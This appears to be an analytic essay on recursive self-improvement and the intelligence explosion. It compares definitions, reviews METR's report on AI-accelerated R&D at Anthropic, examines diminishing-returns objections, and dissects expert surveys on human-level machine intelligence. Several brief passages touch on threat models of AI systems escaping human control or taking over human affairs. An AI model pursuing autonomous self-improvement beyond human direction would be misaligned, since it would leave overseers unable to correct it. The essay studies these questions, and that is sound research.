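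He also proves that an AAI-3 system, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 with finite resources. The proof assumes that every quality below its threshold keeps rising by at least some fixed amount per unit of resources spent, and that the system's lead over human experts does too. For example, a score that rises by at least 0.01 per unit will go from 0.5 to 0.9 within 40 units. These assumptions rule out stalling, but whether such a system could stall is the point in dispute.

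### What is the "self" that improves?

Even authors who agree that self-improvement is a route to superintelligence often mean different processes by it.

In the older sense of recursive self-improvement, a single program rewrites itself. Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". In a 2007 chapter that Cunningham quotes, he described it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He expected true recursive self-improvement to appear only after the program had achieved considerable general intelligence.

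Yampolskiy distinguishes recursive self-improvement from two ordinary ways that software changes itself. Some computer viruses modify their own code to escape detection, without getting better at anything. Other programs tune themselves to perform better but keep the same basic method. On his account, only a recursively self-improving program could replace its basic method repeatedly. He knew of no working example in 2015, and Zhang and colleagues find that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level since.

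Yampolskiy adds that such a program would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, which makes a prediction part of the definition. The system whose recalcitrance is I squared becomes a better designer with every step, but its returns diminish, so on this reading it would not be recursively self-improving.

He also noticed that if a program replaces most of its code in each generation, it is unclear what "self" stays the same, and he suggested the term "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks again what the "self" is, now that people apply "self-improvement" to AI systems that write code for the companies developing them. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, avoids the difficulty by describing a chain of separate systems, each of which designs and creates a better one.

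In the newer sense, the thing that improves is a laboratory, including its staff. Yampolskiy called this "indirect" recursive improvement, but he doubted that it was really self-improvement while the human scientists stayed the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI can make this assistance more productive, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the other two. The paper uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a process in which AI does most of the work of generating, testing and implementing improvements, with limited human direction.

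In a June 2026 newsletter that Cunningham quotes, Clark similarly distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies become more productive and the gains compound.

This ambiguity can make one company appear to contradict itself. In June 2026, Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was already beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, according to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), a Japanese explainer. Progress had accelerated over the summer, but the two statements also used different definitions. Anthropic's June definition required full autonomy, while Amodei was describing AI's growing ability to help develop the next generation. Kyunghyang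 Shinmun's *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a Korean article from August 2026, reports Bostrom's cautious view that recursive self-improvement was only showing early signs, because current systems could not learn continuously.

In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which Ball says has never happened. Even humans do not do this, since parents pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them. Ball, who works at OpenAI, wants the distinction partly for political reasons. He opposes both handing control of AI development to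 AI and banning the use of AI to improve AI.

Ball's terms, "weak recursion" and "strong recursion", make it easier to specify who is in charge of the process. They indicate little about its speed, and Ball writes that weak recursion could bring faster progress than any seen so far. In terms of Bostrom's equation, they identify who supplies the optimization power but don't specify the recalcitrance, so progress could explode under weak recursion or stall under strong recursion.

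The terms "weak" and "strong" may also cause confusion. Zhang and colleagues call a system "weak" if it improves its performance within a fixed method, and "strong" if it improves its ability to improve. A laboratory whose AI tools made it steadily better at building AI tools would be weak in Ball's sense, because people were still directing the work, but would have much in common with what Zhang and colleagues call strong.

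### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. They defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This definition combines rapid growth with full autonomy, so a laboratory that sped up enormously while people stayed in charge would not clearly qualify.

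Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, though in another passage of the paper only one is counted as rejecting the possibility of autonomous improvement.

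Participants could accept the possibility without expecting an explosion. In sixteen interviews, they raised technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas.

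Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture of scepticism in which talking about an intelligence explosion could damage someone's reputation. Some participants pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

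Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way, although two disliked "intelligence explosion". One company researcher saw self-improvement as a much more gradual change, and objected to treating it as something that is absent today and will suddenly work one day.

The numbers apply to this group, not to AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts.

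### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the pace of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, though with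 much uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the estimate as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

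The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders cannot easily judge the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to speed up.

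Whether METR found recursive self-improvement depends on whose meaning is used.

| Meaning | Does METR's finding satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| AI is a key input into making better AI (Ball's weak recursion) | Yes |
| AI companies become more productive and the gains compound (Clark's prosaic version) | Probably |
| One program rewrites itself (Yudkowsky's seed AI) | No |
| AI does most of the work, with limited human direction (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | No |
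| AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously (Anthropic; Ball's strong recursion) | No |

The second row is marked only "probably" because compounding requires each gain to help produce the next. METR's finding that AI's contribution was growing over time is consistent with that, but Ball points out that companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI for programming, experiments and analysis. METR's statement about training compute does not cover this, so some of the growth may come from spending more on AI assistance and not from better assistants. Ball also suspects that human researchers usually specify the "well-specified tasks", which would be a further reason to class the result as weak recursion.

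In a post written after METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. His test is that people are less and less involved and that progress keeps making further progress faster. METR's report gives some evidence of acceleration and much less evidence that people's involvement is shrinking.

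### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

The main objection to Good's argument is that improvement gets harder. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made this objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science is already a recursively self-improving system, because discoveries lead to tools and methods that help produce more discoveries. Yet scientific progress has been roughly steady despite enormous growth in the number of scientists and the money they spend. He expected AI research to meet the same resistance. According to Field and colleagues, he concluded that such constraints prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human comprehension and control.

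The philosopher David Thorstad gave a more systematic version in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, it has taken more and more researchers to keep computer chips improving at their historical pace. A process can also run only as fast as its slowest essential part, so slow experiments or hardware development may still hold back progress in software, and hardware eventually reaches physical limits. Thorstad adds that the claim that growth would be explosive and sustained is extraordinary and needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

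Both objections amount to saying that recalcitrance rises, but how quickly the system improves depends on how fast it rises. In the earlier example, a system with constant recalcitrance reaches 100 at t = 4.6. Growth is no longer exponential if recalcitrance equals the square root of I or I itself, but the system still reaches 100, at t = 18 in the first case and t = 99 in the second.

One reply is that human science is a poor test because the scientists stay the same. Yampolskiy observes that human AI researchers get better tools but not better brains. If AI systems do the research, the researchers improve too, and their number can grow. Erdil and Barnett, in a 2025 essay that Cunningham quotes, describe AI researchers finding more efficient algorithms, which let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find even better algorithms. Effort could then grow faster than intelligence.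 If doubling I quadruples the research effort, a system with recalcitrance equal to I grows exponentially after all and reaches 100 at t = 4.6.

Whether self-improvement can sustain itself depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of research. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that it does not. On the best data he had, the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI ran it without people. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his estimate.

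METR's report, published about two months later, found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is a direct reply to Thorstad's argument about slow parts. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes the finding as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

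The finding is stronger evidence against a near-term obstacle than against Naam's estimate. A company can double its pace with AI's help without having a self-sustaining loop, just as a factory can double its output with better tools and still depend on its workers. To test Naam's estimate, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to the next when human effort and spending stay the same, and METR's published figures do not isolate that.

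Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, says he does not know whether there will be an intelligence explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, whether or not one happens.

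## What happened when Bostrom and Müller put the idea to experts?

Between November 2012 and mid-2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked experts when machines would reach roughly human ability, and how soon they might then go far beyond it. The questions did not use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so the results apply to superintelligence only as far as the wording of the questions matches that definition.

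### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to 549 people in four groups. Eighty-eight had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 111 had attended AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. About 250 belonged to the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The other 100 were the most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers.

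Bostrom and Müller received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The number of people who replied may be slightly lower, because anyone who belonged to two groups was counted in both.

Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, whose participants were mostly theorists and often doubted large claims about easy progress in AI. He and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. Most participants at the Oxford conferences did technical work and wanted AI research to return to general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a 2017 report on a later survey, notes that the AGI attendees were the most likely to reply and formed the largest group of respondents, with 72 of the 170 replies. Only 29 replies came from the 100 most-cited authors.

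The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided". If other sceptics also refused, the results would be too optimistic. To check, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, from the Thessaloniki group and the most-cited authors, and pressed them to answer. Of the three who did, two were from the most-cited group and expected human-level ability earlier than their group's median, while the one from Thessaloniki expected it later. Three replies are too few to show whether the results were skewed, and anyone as firmly opposed as Dreyfus would probably have refused the second request too.

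### From a definition to a questionnaire

Besides avoiding the phrase "human-level", Müller and Bostrom avoided established terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", because respondents might associate them with particular groups or opinions. They defined HLMI by what a machine could do, requiring it to be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

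Bostrom and Müller later asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the questions, although it did appear in the invitation to the most-cited authors, in the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book.

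| | HLMI | The later question | Bostrom's 2014 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what | Most professions | Most professions | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Compared with whom | A typical human | Every human | Humans (in chapter 3, the best current minds) |
| How much better | At least as good | Greatly surpasses | Greatly exceeds |
| Self-improvement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

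The biggest difference is between "most" and "virtually all". Suppose a machine far surpassed everyone in 60% of professions, including accounting, translation and radiology, but could not do original science or plan a military campaign. It would meet the later question's threshold but not the 2014 definition, because science and strategy are among the abilities Bostrom cares about most. If it were also poor at AI research, it could not start an intelligence explosion.

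The word "professions" may have the opposite effect. Nurses and plumbers need physical skill, while Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance. A respondent who expected robots to lag behind software might therefore have given a later date for HLMI than for a machine that could do only cognitive work.

"Every human" is closer to the best minds of chapter 3 than to the unspecified "humans" of chapter 2. The online form printed "any human", but most readers would probably have understood the two phrases the same way. The question also does not clearly require a single system, so respondents could have imagined a separate superhuman program for each profession, which would be more like many AlphaGos than one intellect.

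Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about the word "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. If a country had ten professions and 60% of its workers were farmers, a machine that could farm would be able to do the job most workers do, but only one of the ten professions.

One expert wrote to say they could not tell what a "typical human" was, though they eventually agreed to answer. The complaint has some force, because a typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an airliner. On a literal reading, a machine that can do neither would match a typical human at those jobs. Most respondents presumably had in mind a typical surgeon or pilot, which is a much higher standard.

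### The answers

Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Replies | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 90% | Far above every human within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
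| Thessaloniki conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Individual answers varied much more than these medians. The overall mean for the 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people chose very distant years. Twenty-eight respondents, about one in six, said there would never be a 90% chance of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Counting them as later than any year would probably move the 90% median beyond 2075.

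The first question was which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make people think about what it would involve before they gave dates. Nearly 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two respondents chose "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, so most of those who ticked the box must have given a year anyway or skipped the question about dates. Cognitive science was the most popular approach. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the basis of today's leading systems, came fourth, fifth and sixth.

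In their summary, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fits the overall median of 75%, but the median among the most-cited authors was 50%. The 30 years start when HLMI arrives, so adding them to 2040 does not give a forecast of superintelligence by 2070. Someone who gave the overall median answers would see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. If the second figure doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives, that implies at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The median answers of the most-cited authors imply at least a 25% chance by 2080. The actual probabilities would be somewhat higher, since HLMI could arrive after the 50% date and superintelligence could follow quickly.

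### Why did the groups disagree about the next 30 years?

The groups' median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were at most ten years apart, but their median probabilities of superintelligence within the following 30 years ranged from 50% to 90%. The AGI attendees gave the 90% figure, and the other three groups were between 50% and 60%. The overall median of 75% therefore matches no group's median and depends heavily on how many AGI attendees replied.

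Selection could explain part of the gap. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose AGI research. Their forecasts would then be earlier than those of equally well-informed people chosen at random. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, also by AI Impacts, reports that in public predictions made since 2000, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI by 2033 and the median researcher in other areas of AI by 2051. These medians are based on only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts also accepts that the forecasts may differ because AGI researchers know more about the question.

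This evidence concerns the arrival of human-level AI, on which the survey's groups differed less. The same optimism could still affect answers to the later question, because someone who expects fast progress up to the human level may expect it to continue. Knowing the organisers is a less likely explanation, because the Thessaloniki participants also knew Müller and their median was only 60%.

The AGI attendees may also have imagined a different kind of HLMI. Forty-six percent of them thought whole brain emulation might contribute to it, compared with none of the most-cited authors. If the first HLMI were a brain emulation, faster hardware alone could make it think much faster than any human. But Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and their predictions, which counts against this explanation.

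### What earlier polls had asked

Müller and Bostrom list four earlier polls and say they tried to make their questions comparable. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom print his results as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, since Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents. The median answer was 50 years, a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, so these early researchers were not especially optimistic. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, which about half of those who answered called negligible and most of the others called substantial.

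People at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, were asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The demanding wording may account for some of this pessimism. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some people may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. He also thought that many respondents were probably students.

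Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe asking 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference about four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's account omits the superhuman milestone, although it is the closest to superintelligence. Participants agreed that this milestone would not come before the others, as AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* also notes, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. The median year by which participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040.

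Some of these participants thought Nobel-quality science might be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because to seem human it would have to hide its superior abilities and imitate human quirks. Müller and Bostrom thought instead that a machine meeting their definition of HLMI could very likely pass the test. However, a machine built to do most jobs well might not need to learn to imitate people in this way.

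In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report the most useful comparison, a poll at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. They defined human-level machine intelligence as one that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. These are the examples from Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, with "common sense" replacing "general wisdom". The 2011 wording is therefore close to a human-level version of his concept. It omits physical work but requires far more breadth than "most human professions".

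The 35 respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey gave median dates of 2028, 2050 and 2150 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey were earlier: 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom call the two questions "quite similar" and do not mention that the definitions differ. An easier definition could explain the earlier dates, especially the 90% date, but different people answered the two surveys and the 2011 group was small. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were self-selected and that their results had limited reliability.

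Bostrom and Müller did not ask when superintelligence would arrive, and neither definition mentions self-improvement. Self-improvement appears only in answers to an open question in 2011 about milestones that would put human-level machine intelligence within five years. One person named an AI that could do AI research at the human level. Another suggested that an AI would have to write the world's best chess program.

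### How much does the survey show about superintelligence?

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions. Their survey shows that many AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 took seriously the possibility that machines would far surpass everyone in most professions. It is weaker evidence that they took superintelligence in Bostrom's sense seriously, because people who thought such machines likely could still have doubted that the machines would excel in virtually all domains.

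The results also don't show how respondents expected the change to happen. Müller and Bostrom interpret the 10% figure for two years as a low probability of a fast takeoff. But a respondent who gave a high probability for 30 years might have been imagining either an intelligence explosion or steady improvements by human engineers.

Their question about good and bad outcomes has a similar problem. They asked about the long-run impact of HLMI but reported the answers under the heading of superintelligence. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the impact would be bad or extremely bad, including 18% for extremely bad, which Bostrom and Müller equated with existential catastrophe on the form. Someone who expected HLMI to cause mass unemployment and then stop improving could have contributed to the 31% without having any view about superintelligence.

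In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asking directly about superintelligence. He reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that 80 replied. His question attributed its definition to Bostrom's 2014 book but used the 1998 wording, with its three examples. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the respondents expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

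Etzioni's results are compatible with Müller and Bostrom's, although they look more sceptical. The AGI attendees, the keenest group in the earlier survey, gave a median estimate of only a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, and thought machines far above every human would probably arrive more than two years after HLMI. Someone with those views in 2016 would also have chosen "more than 25 years", meaning after 2041, so Etzioni's options could not separate that group from much more cautious researchers.

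Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that a distant danger can still be serious. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

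## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

Later researchers kept the abbreviation HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's survey but changed the threshold. AI Impacts has used a much more demanding threshold in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* presents results from an online forecasting survey that limited HLMI to cognitive tasks.

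| Survey | HLMI exists when machines can... |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Do every cognitive task better than humans |

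Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey by 2047, and those in the AI Futures Project's survey by 2030. The AI Futures Project's date is ten years earlier than Müller and Bostrom's, even though its threshold for mental work is much harder to meet (beating people at every task, rather than matching a typical worker in most professions). Its respondents had seen another decade of progress, and they were a different kind of group. To find out how much the definition matters, researchers have to give different definitions to similar people at the same time, as Grace and colleagues did.

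### HLMI and full automation of labor

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with particular views would not be more likely to take part.

Most participants saw only some of the questions. One randomly chosen group of 1,714 gave dates for HLMI. Another 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and excluded cases such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

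Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, which gave a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100% and passes as close as possible to the three points. They then averaged the curves year by year. The survey's "50% date" is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

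| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, originally meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation, according to *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee. On that reading, a machine that could do every task could also do every job, so HLMI could not arrive before FAOL. Yet respondents in all three surveys forecast HLMI decades before FAOL.

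In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw answers from 2023 and found that the gamma distribution often could not pass through all three of a person's points, because it has only two adjustable parameters. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The overall results hardly changed when he refitted the data with more flexible curves. The gap is also obvious in the median answers before any fitting.

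| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap is more reliable than the exact date of 2116. About half of the FAOL group answered only for periods of up to 50 years, and their median probability for 50 years was 10%. Their later probabilities come from fitted curves, which all eventually approach 100%, even for someone who thinks full automation may well never happen. The average also doesn't show how sharply the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 were divided. Adamczewski found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

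### What could explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people reacted to the wording rather than the event. But the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so researchers who expected a catastrophe to delay AI for decades would have given later dates for FAOL. The LessWrong post questions this explanation because few people would have read the wording so carefully and the HLMI dates leave little time for a severe enough war or pandemic. In the raw answers, a 10% chance was 5 years away for HLMI and 40 for FAOL, so the catastrophe would also have to be both very likely and very soon to explain the gap.

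The two groups also answered different questions beforehand. Before dating FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most often choosing one in computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own. The HLMI group instead estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Respondents expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do any task on the list. If people treated the examples as typical of "every task" or "all occupations", the FAOL group would naturally have given later dates.

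People may also have understood "task" more narrowly than Grace intended. A hospital manager's tasks might include drawing up a staff rota, but the job also involves noticing that a department is in trouble and deciding what to do about it. A machine that could do any clearly specified task might still fail at such a job. The LessWrong author's best guess is that the explanation is related to what people imagine a task to be.

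Respondents may also have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. They would then have to believe that robots will need more than 50 years of AI-assisted research to match human hands. The tasks included physical ones, such as folding laundry and wiring a house, which makes this explanation less likely, though each person saw only four of the 39 tasks.

Finally, the phrase "full automation of labor" may have made respondents think of actual workplaces, even though they were told to ignore adoption. If so, they expected several decades in which machines could do any job better and more cheaply but employers still hired people.

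A commenter on the post suggests that automating every job, including the chief executive's, would amount to an AI takeover, and that respondents may have given a distant date to avoid admitting this could happen. But "every task" also includes the chief executive's decisions, so the explanation works only if respondents noticed this implication when asked about jobs and missed it when asked about tasks.

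AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the HLMI group was not systematically more optimistic or better informed than the FAOL group. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gap, because it appeared in three surveys. But the definition, the instruction about disruption and the preceding questions all differed between the groups, so the experiment measures only their combined effect.

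The LessWrong post suggests a further test that the existing data would allow. Some respondents happened to receive harder tasks than others before they estimated when HLMI would arrive. If those respondents also gave later dates for HLMI, the tasks must have influenced what they took "every task" to mean. Separating the other explanations would require a new survey that changed one feature at a time.

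The choice between the two results matters because most articles that give a date from the survey give only one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight, which, together with his other changes to the method, gives a 50% date of 2073. A combined figure would make it harder for people to choose whichever date suits them. But it falls between two very different sets of answers, and nothing in the data supports or contradicts weighting them equally.

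### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire calls a small, an even and a high chance. They gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability for each.

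Both forms of the question should produce the same forecast, because they ask for points on the same curve. But in 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In the raw responses, the median answer was 20 years when the question asked how long until the chance reached 50%, but 30% when it asked for the chance within 20 years.

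The same thing happened with questions about single occupations. About 85% of respondents who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of automating retail sales chose 2043 or earlier. When others were asked for the chance by 2043, half said 50% or less.

This is a cleaner experiment than the comparison of HLMI with FAOL, because the definition stayed the same and AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random. The longest period for HLMI was 40 years instead of 50, a small flaw caused by a mistake in the 2016 survey that later rounds repeated for consistency. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

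The 17-year difference between the two forms is larger than the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The difference doesn't explain the fall, because both surveys used both forms. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The 2023 survey included authors from four more venues, but people from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

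In the October 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add an estimate that did not ask respondents for a forecast. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The 19-year estimate is much closer to the HLMI forecast, but it is for a lower threshold than either definition sets, because each respondent considered only one area.

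### What researchers expected after HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked whether HLMI would lead to an intelligence explosion. They used different versions of the question, which correspond roughly to the three kinds of definition (by process, by effects and by performance). About 300 people answered each version in 2023.

The version about the process presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct.

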